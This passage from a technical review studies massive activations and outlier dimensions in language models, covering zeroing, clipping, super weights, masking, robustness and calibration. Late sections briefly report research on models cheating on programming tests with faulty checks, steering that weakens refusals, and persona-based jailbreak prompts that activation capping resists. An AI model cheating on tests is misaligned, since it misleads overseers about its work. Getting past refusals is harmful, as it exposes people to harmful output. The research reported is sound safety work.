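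That conclusion does not apply to the residual stream. A value inside a feed-forward block affects that block's output, but a massive activation in the residual stream sets the scale of the input to every later block at that token. Activations can also be important even if they are rare, as with the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, which occur at only two tokens in a text.

### The constant matters, not the information

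Sun and colleagues separated the effect of a massive activation's typical value from the effect of its variation between texts. They ran LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B up to the layer where massive activations first appear, changed only those activations, and let the rest of the forward pass continue as usual. They changed at most four numbers in the smaller model and two in the larger one. In one version, they replaced each activation with its mean over 100 text sequences.

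| Model and operation | Perplexity, WikiText | Perplexity, C4 | Perplexity, PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B, zeroed | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mean replacement | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, zeroed | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
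| LLaMA2-13B, mean replacement | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

WikiText, C4 and PG-19 are text datasets, and the accuracy is an average over five question-answering and reasoning tasks. Three of the tasks offer two choices and the other two usually offer four. After zeroing, neither model scored above the roughly 40% that random guessing would get.

As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of activations of near-median size, which did no harm. This control is weak on its own because setting a value of 0.2 to zero hardly changes the hidden state. Replacing massive activations with their means is more informative, because it removes anything they could carry about the text. The models still work, so they must depend on the activations' constant values.

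The constant matters so much because the weights in later layers were trained with the sink's fixed key and short value vector in place. Without the massive activations, normalisation no longer shrinks the token's ordinary entries. Its key and value then depend on its own content, so later tokens that attend to it receive an unfamiliar input instead of the usual harmless constant. This fits the loss of sinks that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw in Llama 3 8B.

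Massive activations vary so little between texts that their mean values were always close to the originals they replaced. The experiment therefore shows that the model can do without these small variations, but it does not show how far the activations can move from their means before predictions get worse.

### Some models survive zeroing

Owen and colleagues repeated both operations in a much wider range of models and got very different results for zeroing. The table shows WikiText perplexity for some of these models, with a start token before each text.

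| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B (July 2024) | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

Mean replacement left perplexity almost unchanged in all the models, including those that had collapsed. Only the mean value therefore seems to matter in these models, but how much their performance depends on it varies enormously.

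The size of a massive activation does not predict how much damage zeroing it causes, and neither does the model family. Gemma 3 models produce values above 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format, so Owen and colleagues had to run them with 32-bit numbers. Zeroing these values barely affected the 12-billion-parameter version but multiplied the perplexity of the 4-billion-parameter version by 25.

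Owen and colleagues noticed a weak pattern: zeroing tends to do more damage in models where massive activations rise quickly, stay level and then fall quickly, as in LLaMA2-7B. In Falcon-2-11B, they grow in several steps, and zeroing them raised perplexity only from 4.91 to 5.28. One possible reason is that the researchers zeroed activations in a single layer, and if later layers add more to the same dimensions, they can restore much of what was removed. This cannot be the full explanation, because activations also keep growing across layers in Gemma 3 4B, which zeroing damaged badly.

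The result can also depend on whether the text begins with a start token. Gemma 7B and both Gemma 2 models had massive activations only when it did. Without the token, there would be no massive activations to zero in these models, and their predictions would also be worse.

### One weight can be enough

Massive activations come from a feed-forward block with unusually large weights, so damaging those weights should have a similar effect to suppressing the activations. Yu and colleagues found that removing just one of these weights, which they call a super weight, can ruin a model. They can locate it with a single prompt by finding a layer where the input and output of the feed-forward block's last matrix both contain an extreme value. The positions of these values in the input and output give the weight's column and row, respectively.

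Yu and colleagues set one super weight in the original Llama-7B to zero and compared the result with removing the 7,000 largest other weights in the model.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Super weight removed, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

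Some of the 7,000 weights were larger than the super weight, so size alone does not identify the important one. The super weight's position matters because it links a large intermediate value to a massive-activation dimension. It writes to dimension 2533 in the second layer of LLaMA2-7B and to dimension 4743 in the fourth layer of LLaMA2-13B, the same dimensions and layers where Sun and colleagues found massive activations.

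Removing the super weight from Llama-7B reduced the massive activation by 75%. Restoring that activation recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, and perplexity remained extremely high. Yu and colleagues conclude that the super weight also has another effect, because it affects the same dimension at every token. The rest of the damage may therefore involve much smaller values at ordinary tokens.

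Removing the super weight shifted predictions towards very common tokens. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely token was "the", at 9.0%. Zeroing last-layer outlier dimensions has the opposite effect in most models. The super weight result is closer to what happened in BERT, and lost context may again be the reason.

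Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) confirmed the effect in five models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They removed the super weights that Yu and colleagues had identified in four models, as well as those in Llama 3 8B. Perplexity rose to 3,543 in Phi-3-mini, 47,951 in OLMo-1B and 42,024 in OLMo-7B, and diverged in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. Multiple-choice scores did not always reveal the collapse. OLMo-7B's score on a test of easy science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, because choosing the likeliest of a few fixed answers is much easier than producing text.

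Subramanian and colleagues also removed the two largest weights from each of five other models, including LLaMA-3.2-3B and Gemma 2 9B, with no measurable effect. They take this as evidence that not all models have super weights. But they chose the weights by size alone, a method Yu and colleagues had already shown to be unreliable. Owen and colleagues' results make the conclusion especially doubtful for LLaMA-3.2-1B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, since both collapsed when their massive activations were zeroed. Gemma 2 9B is a more plausible exception because it survived that test too.

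Mixture-of-experts models, a newer design, can have the same weakness in their experts, which are feed-forward sub-networks. Each token passes through only a few of the many experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2026) describes a very small group of experts that is crucial to open models of this kind.

### Hybrid models lose retrieval first

In hybrid models, where only some layers use full attention, zeroing massive activations does more selective damage. Su and colleagues tested six such models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters. They zeroed the first token's four largest values before every full-attention layer. The table shows averages over the six models.

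| Test | Normal | Four values zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 70.1% | 66.8% |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 51.1% | 45.7% |
| FDA, extracting facts from documents | 45.4% | 15.3% |
| Hardest test of finding hidden text | 36.9% | 4.3% |
| WikiText perplexity | 11.6 | 20.1 |

Perplexity less than doubled in the hybrid models, but rose more than a thousandfold in LLaMA2-13B. The difference is probably because most layers in the hybrids use linear attention and can keep working when full attention fails. The hybrids' scores fell most on tests that require finding an exact detail in a long text, a task for which full attention is especially useful.

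Zeroing more values did not always do more damage. The table below shows average accuracy over ten tasks for the three models with 1.3 billion parameters.

| Full-attention layers | None zeroed | One zeroed | Two zeroed | Four zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in twelve | 62.5% | 62.6% | 61.1% | 25.9% |
| One in six | 63.6% | 60.6% | 44.7% | 49.6% |
| One in three | 65.4% | 60.8% | 60.4% | 34.8% |

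In the first model, one of the hidden-text tests stayed at 100% with two values zeroed per layer and dropped to 0% with four. In the second model, zeroing two was worse than zeroing four. Normalisation may explain this pattern. Zeroing some of the large values changes the ratios among those that remain, which can turn the token's key in a direction that disrupts later tokens more than a missing sink would. Su and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their results show that a slightly larger intervention can do harm even when a small one does not.

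Zeroing a token's massive activations also shrinks its normalisation divisor, which enlarges the token's other entries. This enlargement isn't the only cause of the harm, because the models still lost substantial accuracy when the massive activations were zeroed and the divisor was held at its original value. The large entries themselves are therefore important to attention.

Mean replacement also did harm in these models. In the two with the most full attention, it lowered average retrieval accuracy from 28.9% to 21.9% and from 47.1% to 21.9%, while zeroing four random dimensions changed little. This appears to contradict the LLaMA2 results, but the two studies used different averages. Sun and colleagues averaged the same massive activation over many texts, so they restored its usual value. Su and colleagues averaged the dimension over all tokens in the current prompt, most of which have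 ordinary values there. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a massive activation of 1,000 would add only 1 to that average, so the replacement removes most of the constant.

Su and colleagues had more success with the opposite intervention, which kept the large values from fading in the layers between full-attention layers, without retraining the models. Average retrieval accuracy across the six hybrids rose from 35.3% to 37.1%. In Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger public model from 2026, scores barely changed. On 198 difficult science questions, for example, the score rose from 77.8% to 78.8%, or two more correct answers. The researchers did not zero massive activations in that model, so the results do not show whether it depends on them.

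### How clipping can change a key

Unlike zeroing, clipping keeps part of each massive activation, but it cuts every value above the threshold to the same magnitude, so the ratio between them is lost. The following calculation illustrates this with the simplified LLaMA2-7B token used earlier, which has massive activations of 2,557 and −1,507 and other entries of 0.2. It does not measure the effect on the model's predictions.

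| Operation | Two largest entries after RMSNorm | Ratio of their sizes | Other entries after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 and −32.5 | 1.70 | 0.004 |
| Clip at 2,000 | 51.1 and −38.5 | 1.33 | 0.005 |
| Clip at 1,000 | 45.3 and −45.3 | 1 | 0.009 |
| Clip at 100 | 45.1 and −45.1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Clip at 10 | 33.6 and −33.6 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Shrink both by the same factor, to 100 and −59 | 54.8 and −32.3 | 1.70 | 0.11 |

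Clipping at 100 turns the two massive activations into 100 and −100. The root mean square falls from 46.4 to 2.2, so the other entries are about 21 times as large after normalisation as they would be without clipping. They are still small compared with the two clipped values, so the bigger change may be the loss of the original ratio between those two.

The effect of clipping depends on the key weights. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the parts of the key matrix that read the two dimensions, clipping changes the sink's key from about $55.1w_1-32.5w_2$ to $45.1w_1-45.1w_2$. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular and equally long, the key turns by only about 14 degrees. But if they are identical, the key shrinks from $22.6w_1$ to close to zero. A threshold of 1,000 would change the ratio of the two activations nearly as much, although it removes much less of each activation.

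Shrinking both values by the same factor leaves the key almost unchanged, which makes it a more promising way to reduce massive activations than ordinary clipping. It needs testing in real models.

Lower thresholds also affect more kinds of outlier. A clip at 100 doesn't change a persistent outlier dimension with values of 10 or 20, while a clip at 10 cuts such a dimension at nearly every token. Qiu and colleagues' gated models tolerated a cap of 10, but those models were trained with it.

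### A mask that spares the largest values

In contrast to these failures, a 2026 masking method called WeMask slightly improved some scores. Shi and colleagues argue that the first token's fixed direction makes attention too rigid. Starting at the layer where massive activations emerge, WeMask zeroes a set share of dimensions in the input to each attention block, but only for the first token. It chooses the dimensions with the largest learned gains in the normalisation step before attention.

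The gain ranking is the same for every text and does not depend on activation size. The mask therefore does not cover a massive-activation dimension with a small gain. The mask also acts on the input to attention, so the massive activation should remain in the residual stream.

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to follow instructions. They applied the mask either only at inference or during fine-tuning as well. The table gives average scores on five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

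| Share of dimensions masked | Mask only when running the model | Mask during fine-tuning too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.43 | – |
| 10% | 64.91 | 64.92 |
| 30% | 64.88 | 64.73 |
| 50% | 64.74 | 64.76 |
| 70% | 64.63 | 64.88 |
| 100% | 37.89 | 62.24 |

The best result without retraining is a gain of about half a point. On ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 science questions, the largest gain was 0.85 points, or ten more correct answers. The paper repeats each test with different random seeds and often reports a standard deviation of zero, but this measures only whether a run is repeatable, not how much the score would change with different questions.

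The control results are more striking than WeMask's gains. Shi and colleagues compared WeMask with masks that zeroed either random dimensions or the dimensions with the largest activations.

| Mask | PIQA | ARC-Challenge | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.30 | 86.69 | 65.15 |
| Largest gains (WeMask) | 81.03 | 87.54 | 64.63 |
| Random dimensions | 56.02 | 57.52 | 53.67 |
| Largest activations | 49.24 | 29.10 | 51.14 |

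Masking the largest activations reduced the model almost to chance performance, as zeroing them did in LLaMA2. WeMask probably works because it leaves most of those activations unmasked. A random mask covering 10% or more of the dimensions is likely to hit a massive activation in at least some layers. That would explain why random masking did so much damage, while zeroing four random dimensions in the hybrids was harmless.

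Two details make the comparison too favorable to WeMask. For each benchmark, Shi and colleagues used the masking share that had scored best on that same benchmark. They also report the StrategyQA baseline as 65.15 here but 64.15 in the paper's main results. If 65.15 is correct, WeMask lowered the StrategyQA score.

The improvement did not carry over reliably to other models. WeMask lowered all five reported scores, by 0.07 to 0.8 points, when applied without retraining to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Qwen3-8B, three scores rose slightly, one fell and one stayed the same.

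For maths and safety tests, Shi and colleagues masked only the first affected layer. In Qwen3-4B, the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 20.3 to as much as 22.1. The largest change was on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. The score there rose from 66.2 to 74.0 with 70% of dimensions masked and to 79.8 with all of them masked. But masking all of them lowered the score on a harder set of maths problems from 43.0 to 38.3.

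The most extreme mask covered all of the first token's input to attention after the emergence layer. Qwen3-4B lost 26.5 points under this mask without fine-tuning, but only 2.2 points after being fine-tuned with it. A trained model's weights depend heavily on the first token's fixed contribution, but a fairly short period of further training can remove most of that dependence.

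## Which changes in behaviour can suppression cause that accuracy scores miss?

A change to a model's activations can leave its average score the same but alter which questions it gets right, which requests it refuses and how easily an attacker can mislead it. Zeroing persistent outlier dimensions made small models much easier to attack, although their accuracy also fell. Most evidence that behaviour can change while the score stays steady comes from compression, which alters many values slightly, so it may not apply to clipping, which alters a few values a lot.

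### Resistance to attack

An adversarial attack makes a small change to a model's input to change its prediction. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues argue that very large activations protect a network against such attacks. They call these activations massive, but in the Pythia models and the small GPT they studied, the large values occur at every token, which makes the activations closer to persistent outlier dimensions.

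The argument concerns the points where a neuron's response changes. ReLU, a simple nonlinear function, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. A neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ switches between the two responses where $w\cdot x+b=0$, and the distance from an input $x$ to that boundary is

$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

For a neuron with weights 0.6 and 0.8 and a bias of −1, the input (0.5, 1) is 0.1 from the boundary where the neuron switches off, so a tiny change can cross it. If the first value is 50 instead of 0.5, the distance is 29.8. The paper proves that a large enough activation keeps the input a chosen distance from every boundary in a layer, provided that the activation dominates the vector and every neuron has enough weight on that activation's dimension.

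The proof covers networks without attention or normalisation. Normalisation weakens the argument because it limits the outlier's size in a block's input, and the learned gain can then shrink the outlier to almost nothing, as Qiu and colleagues found. Normalisation could also protect a model in a different way, since a large outlier raises the divisor and so shrinks small disturbances in the other dimensions. Zeroing the outlier would remove both kinds of protection.

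Fahradyan and colleagues zeroed the largest activations in trained models, then attacked the models by slightly changing the vectors that represent the input tokens. The table also gives the number of boundaries that cross a small region around each input.

| Model | Activations zeroed | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged under attack | Nearby boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT | None | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
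| Small GPT | Four largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| Small GPT | Four random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia-160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| Pythia-160M | Six largest | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| Pythia-160M | Six random | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

The boundaries moved closer, as the theory predicts, and the attack left far fewer predictions unchanged. But accuracy also fell by half or more. A damaged model often scores its top prediction only slightly above the alternatives, so a small disturbance can change that prediction whatever caused the damage. Zeroing random activations barely affected accuracy, so it does not control for this. In the Pythia result, very few predictions withstood the attack even before suppression. The percentages fit a sample of 512 predictions, which would mean that the number unchanged fell from 34 to 5.

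Mean replacement would be a better test because it preserved accuracy in LLaMA2, so any loss of robustness would be easier to interpret. A second control could add enough random noise to lower accuracy as much as zeroing does.

The paper also reports that Pythia-1.4B became more robust during training as its large activations grew. This is weaker evidence of a causal link, because many other properties of a model change at the same time.

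### Large dimensions that respond to a text's subject

In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) argue that some large dimensions, which they call domain-critical dimensions, carry information about a text's subject. If so, the effects of suppressing outliers are harder to predict than they would be if outliers were only constants. By contrast, Sun and colleagues found that massive activations hardly vary between texts, and Shi and colleagues found that the first token's whole hidden state in Qwen3-4B pointed in nearly the same direction across different tasks.

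Roh and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For each subject, they used 50 questions to identify dimensions and another 50 to test them. They first zeroed each dimension in turn, in every layer, and ranked the dimensions by how much accuracy fell.

| Dimension zeroed in each subject | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 73.3% |
| Most harmful | 42.0% | 22.0% |
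| Second most harmful | 46.8% | 38.7% |
| Fifth most harmful | 50.7% | 63.4% |
| 100th most harmful | 54.3% | 72.0% |

The smaller drops may be partly due to chance. Each question is worth 2 percentage points, and Roh and colleagues used the same 50 questions to rank thousands of dimensions and to calculate these scores. Chance cannot explain the 51-point drop in Qwen3-8B, which left the model below the 25% expected from guessing.

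They then looked for a way to find such dimensions without zeroing each one. For dimension $j$, their importance score averages the activation $h$ over the $T$ tokens of a prompt, takes the absolute value, and averages the result over $L$ layers and $N$ prompts:

$$s_j=\frac{1}{LN}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h^{n}_{l,t,j}\right|$$

The 100 highest-scoring dimensions included 89% of the ten most harmful ones. Zeroing the top-scoring dimension lowered accuracy by 11.4 points on average. This is cleaner evidence than the table because the score does not use accuracy.

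In Gemma 2 2B, several of these dimensions respond to recognisable kinds of token. Dimension 1046 takes large values at numbers and mathematical symbols, and dimension 2106 does so at biological terms such as "ATP". For a question about cellular respiration, dimension 334's average value across the layers was 2,048 at the start token, 147 at "biology" and 138 at "Krebs".

Both views could be right about dimension 334. Its value at the start token may be a constant, as Sun and colleagues would expect, while its values at later tokens depend on the text. Zeroing the dimension removes the start-token value along with the later ones, so the resulting loss of accuracy does not show that the model needed the information about biology. The importance score also combines these values, and a value of 2,048 at one token adds about 20 to the average over a 100-token prompt.

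Clipping could affect the two parts differently. A threshold of 200 would cut the start token's value but leave values near 140 unchanged. A threshold of 100 would reduce "biology" and "Krebs" to the same value.

Roh and colleagues also tested whether these dimensions can steer a model's output. Activation steering adds a vector $v$ to the hidden state. They calculated $v$ as the average hidden state for questions the model answered correctly minus the average for those it got wrong. They then used a mask $m$, which is 1 for the selected dimensions and 0 for the rest, to restrict the change:

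$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha\,(m\odot v)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In Gemma 2 2B, this raised average accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 1.5 when they steered every dimension. The restricted version did better in 34 subjects and worse in 5. But they reported the best setting for each method, and 3.1 points is only about one and a half questions per subject.

In a separate test, steering selected high-magnitude dimensions weakened refusals of harmful requests more than steering the same number of random dimensions. This shows that changing only high-magnitude dimensions can affect refusals. It isn't direct evidence about clipping outliers, because the test used steering and the selected set covered 13% of all dimensions, far more than the handful usually called outliers.

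### Repeated words and the sink mechanism

Some changes appear only on unusual inputs. When asked to repeat one word many times, some models start producing unrelated text, which can include passages memorised from their training data. Yona and colleagues trace this to the neurons that create the first-token sink, which also turn the repeated tokens into sinks and so disrupt the output.

Newer models show part of this pattern. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports first-token sink scores below 1% in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2-7B when the input was a single repeated token, using the usual attention threshold of 0.3. Repetition therefore disrupts the normal sink in these models, but this result is not evidence that their output also goes wrong.

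Yona and colleagues prevented the drift by holding the responsible neuron at an ordinary value for every token after the first. The first token kept its massive activation. Scores on five general benchmarks changed by less than two points in each of the three models tested. Targeted suppression can therefore fix a fault that those benchmarks do not detect, and suppression could also cause such a fault without lowering the scores.

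### Different answers behind the same average

If a modified model gets 50 questions wrong that it used to get right, and 50 right that it used to get wrong, its accuracy stays the same. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call these changes flips. They found many flips in compressed models whose accuracy was close to the original's. The compressed models were also significantly worse at writing free-form answers.

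Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 comparisons between original and compressed models. The typical share of answers that changed between right and wrong was about five times the typical change in accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but they got different questions right in 128 of these.

In an extreme example, Singh compared two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 maths problems. Their accuracy differed by 0.58 points, but 9.1% of answers were correct only in the first version and 8.5% only in the second.

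These results concern compression, but gains and losses can also cancel out under suppression. Shi and colleagues' mask raised the number of correct answers on ARC-Challenge by ten. The model could have gained ten answers and lost none, or gained 60 and lost 50. Some of LLaMA2's answers could also have flipped after mean replacement, even though its accuracy barely changed, but its almost identical perplexity makes large changes unlikely.

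Flips alone do not capture every change either. Dutta and colleagues also recommend KL divergence, which measures how far a new set of probabilities $q$ has moved from the original set $p$:

$$D(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_t p_t\log\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

| Probabilities of two answers before | After | Does the answer change? | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 49% and 51% | Yes | 0.0008 |
| 90% and 10% | 60% and 40% | No | 0.23 |

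A flip can come from a tiny change, while a much larger one can leave the answer the same.

### Refusals, long texts and reasoning

A model's refusal rate can change even when its accuracy is steady. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) compared five models before and after compression. Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on medical questions better than the other four, but its refusal rate on a medical safety test fell from 37.3% to 30.7% when it was compressed to 4-bit numbers.

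*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) notes that compression has increased refusals in some studies and reduced them in others, depending on the model and method. It adds that these studies did not compare compression with random errors of the same size. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether a particular method changed refusals or whether any errors of that size would have.

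The closest evidence on outlier suppression comes from Shi and colleagues' mask, which changed Qwen3-4B's score on wrongful refusals far more than its average scores on knowledge and reasoning. A model that refuses fewer harmless requests may also refuse fewer harmful ones, so a test needs both kinds of request. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) studies a related problem, the compression of stored keys and values, and its test design would be suitable here. It tracks whether the model starts complying with each harmful prompt it previously refused, and uses 450 safe prompts to check for excessive refusals.

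Tests on long texts can reveal damage that short questions miss. In the hybrid models described earlier, zeroing massive activations harmed retrieval far more than everyday reasoning. In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) found a similar division for another kind of outlier, large values in attention queries and keys. These values matter for using information in the prompt, but much less for recalling facts learned in training. A test of factual recall could therefore miss the damage from suppressing these values.

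An average over a whole text can also miss where in the text a change occurs. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes a small pilot in which adding a gate to attention reduced the average largest activation from 74.9 to 36.2. Recall from the first quarter of the text rose from 20.6% to 35.7%, while recall from the last quarter stayed at about 36%. The texts were only 768 tokens long, and the models were trained with the gate, so the pilot does not show what clipping would do to a model that has already been trained.

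Suppression can also affect reasoning tests differently. The same mask improved Qwen3-4B's score on school maths at some settings but lowered its score on harder problems at the most extreme setting. A single reasoning score would not have shown both effects.

### Capping a direction instead of a dimension

Activation capping also limits values inside a model, but it acts on a direction linked to behaviour. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted models to play 275 roles and recorded their hidden states. They subtracted the average state for these roles from the average for the model's usual assistant persona. The difference, $v$, is a direction that measures how closely the model keeps to that persona.

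The intervention sets a minimum $\tau$ for the hidden state's component along $v$:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\,0)$$

If $v$ has length 1 and the threshold is 10, a component of 4 along $v$ rises to 10, while a component of 12 does not change. Everything perpendicular to $v$ also stays the same. Clipping an outlier dimension instead changes any large value in that dimension, regardless of what that value does in the model.

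Lu and colleagues capped activations in 8 of 64 layers in Qwen3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. This cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used a harmful persona to get around the models' safeguards. It did not reduce overall performance on four benchmarks covering instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved individual scores.

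The researchers chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, which may make the results look better than they would on new prompts. They ranked settings by the sum of the percentage changes across the benchmarks, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. However, they also plotted the separate scores for the chosen settings. The threshold was close to the average for ordinary assistant responses, so many of these could fall below it and be changed somewhat.

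Creative writing should be tested separately. Lu and colleagues found that asking a model to write in a particular author's voice moves it away from its assistant persona. Capping pushes the model back, but none of the four benchmarks measures whether this makes its writing worse.

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, capped Qwen3.5-27B's activations along directions linked to cheating to discourage it from cheating on programming tasks. On tasks with faulty tests that the model could pass only by cheating, its cheating rate fell from 27% to 3% or less. Its success rate on normal tasks did not change significantly. A written instruction worked about as well, reducing cheating to 2%.

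One of Meek and colleagues' cheating directions also affected behaviour outside programming. When they added it to the hidden states while the model wrote stories, the characters lied more often. They used ordinary steering, which changes every token, so capping may have smaller side effects.

Other work on steering suggests such side effects are common. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found systematic effects on behaviours the researchers had not targeted. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) selected settings that changed a behaviour while keeping the loss of capability within a fixed limit. With a limit of 1%, only 37.5% of the settings that changed the model met both goals on new data. Some settings that passed the chosen benchmarks still harmed abilities those benchmarks did not test.

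### What a test for unintended change must measure

A useful test compares the original and modified models on the same prompts. It should measure:

- how many answers change in each direction, and how far the probabilities move even when the answer stays the same
- how many answers change when the original model runs again under slightly different conditions, as in *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which varies the batch size and the order of the inputs
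- whether random changes of the same size, or ones that lower accuracy by the same amount, have similar effects
- refusals of both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous
- multi-step reasoning, free-form writing and retrieval from each part of a long text
- responses to attacks and unusual inputs, including long repetitions.

The researchers should also decide in advance how large a change in accuracy they would accept. If $p$ is the share of answers that change between right and wrong, and $m$ is the acceptable change, Singh estimates the number of questions needed as

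$$n=\left(\frac{2.49\sqrt{p}}{m}\right)^2$$

When 14% of answers change, which is typical for MMLU under compression, about 2,160 questions give an 80% chance of confirming that accuracy stays within a two-point limit if its true change is zero. A one-point limit requires four times as many questions.

When Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 XL, three of 10,000 sequences produced extreme losses. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 sequences would contain no such failure about 74% of the time, so rare failures need a separate search.

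## Can clipping at inference time improve calibration?

Clipping large activations can improve calibration in image classifiers, but no published study appears to have tested whether clipping outlier dimensions does the same in a language model. Given the known mechanisms, clipping could make a language model more or less confident, depending on the layer and the kind of outlier. To be useful, it would also have to outperform temperature scaling, a single-parameter correction that leaves the model's top-ranked answers unchanged.

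### Expected calibration error

The most common measure of calibration in deep learning is expected calibration error (ECE), according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). Researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, then compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

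Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 answers and three bins.

| Answers in the bin | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 55% | 5 points | 1.0 |
| 300 | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 500 | 95% | 85% | 10 points | 5.0 |

The ECE is 9%, but this does not show the direction of the error. In this example, the model is underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the other two. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also subtracts overall accuracy from average confidence, which here gives 78.5 − 71.5, or 7 points of overconfidence.

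The 11 models tested, including GPT-o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic questions, but most were underconfident on easier science questions. Lowering confidence on every question would therefore improve calibration on the logic questions but worsen it for most models on the science questions.

A low ECE does not make confidence useful either. If the model in the example gave every answer a confidence of 71.5%, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is lower when predictions are better. If all answers in a bin have the same confidence, the score is 0.194 for the original model and 0.204 for the version with constant confidence.

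### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed in 2017, divides every logit $z_t$ by the same number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_t=\frac{e^{z_t/T}}{\sum_s e^{z_s/T}}$$

Researchers choose $T$ on a labelled validation set to minimise the average negative log probability of the correct answers. A value above 1 lowers confidence. Halving the logits, as in the earlier example, is the same as setting $T=2$.

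Temperature scaling never changes the order of the answers, so it leaves accuracy the same, but clipping may change both. Clipping might have an advantage in that it could correct the model's confidence more on some inputs than on others, whereas temperature scaling uses the same $T$ for all of them.

### The case from image classifiers

The case for clipping comes from earlier work on image classifiers, which compute their logits by applying a single linear layer to the last layer of features. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) found that images unlike the training data produced unusually large values in some of these features. If a feature has a value of 10 and a weight of 0.8 for "cat", it adds 8 to the "cat" logit. Clipping the feature at 2 reduces this to 1.6.

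ReAct clips every feature in that layer at the same threshold. The researchers tested it on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and used the logits to detect images from outside those categories. For every result in the table, they set the detector's cut-off so that it accepts 95% of images from the 1,000 categories.

| Share of activations below the threshold | Unfamiliar images wrongly accepted | Accuracy on familiar images |
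|---|---|---|
| 100% (no clipping) | 58.4% | 75.1% |
| 99% | 44.6% | 75.1% |
| 90% | 31.4% | 73.8% |
| 80% | 41.5% | 71.9% |
| 65% | 74.6% | 67.1% |

Moderate clipping nearly halved the errors in detecting unfamiliar images, but heavy clipping made detection worse than no clipping. This shows that clipping can reduce overconfidence on such images, but the test did not measure ECE, so it does not show that the remaining confidence matches accuracy.

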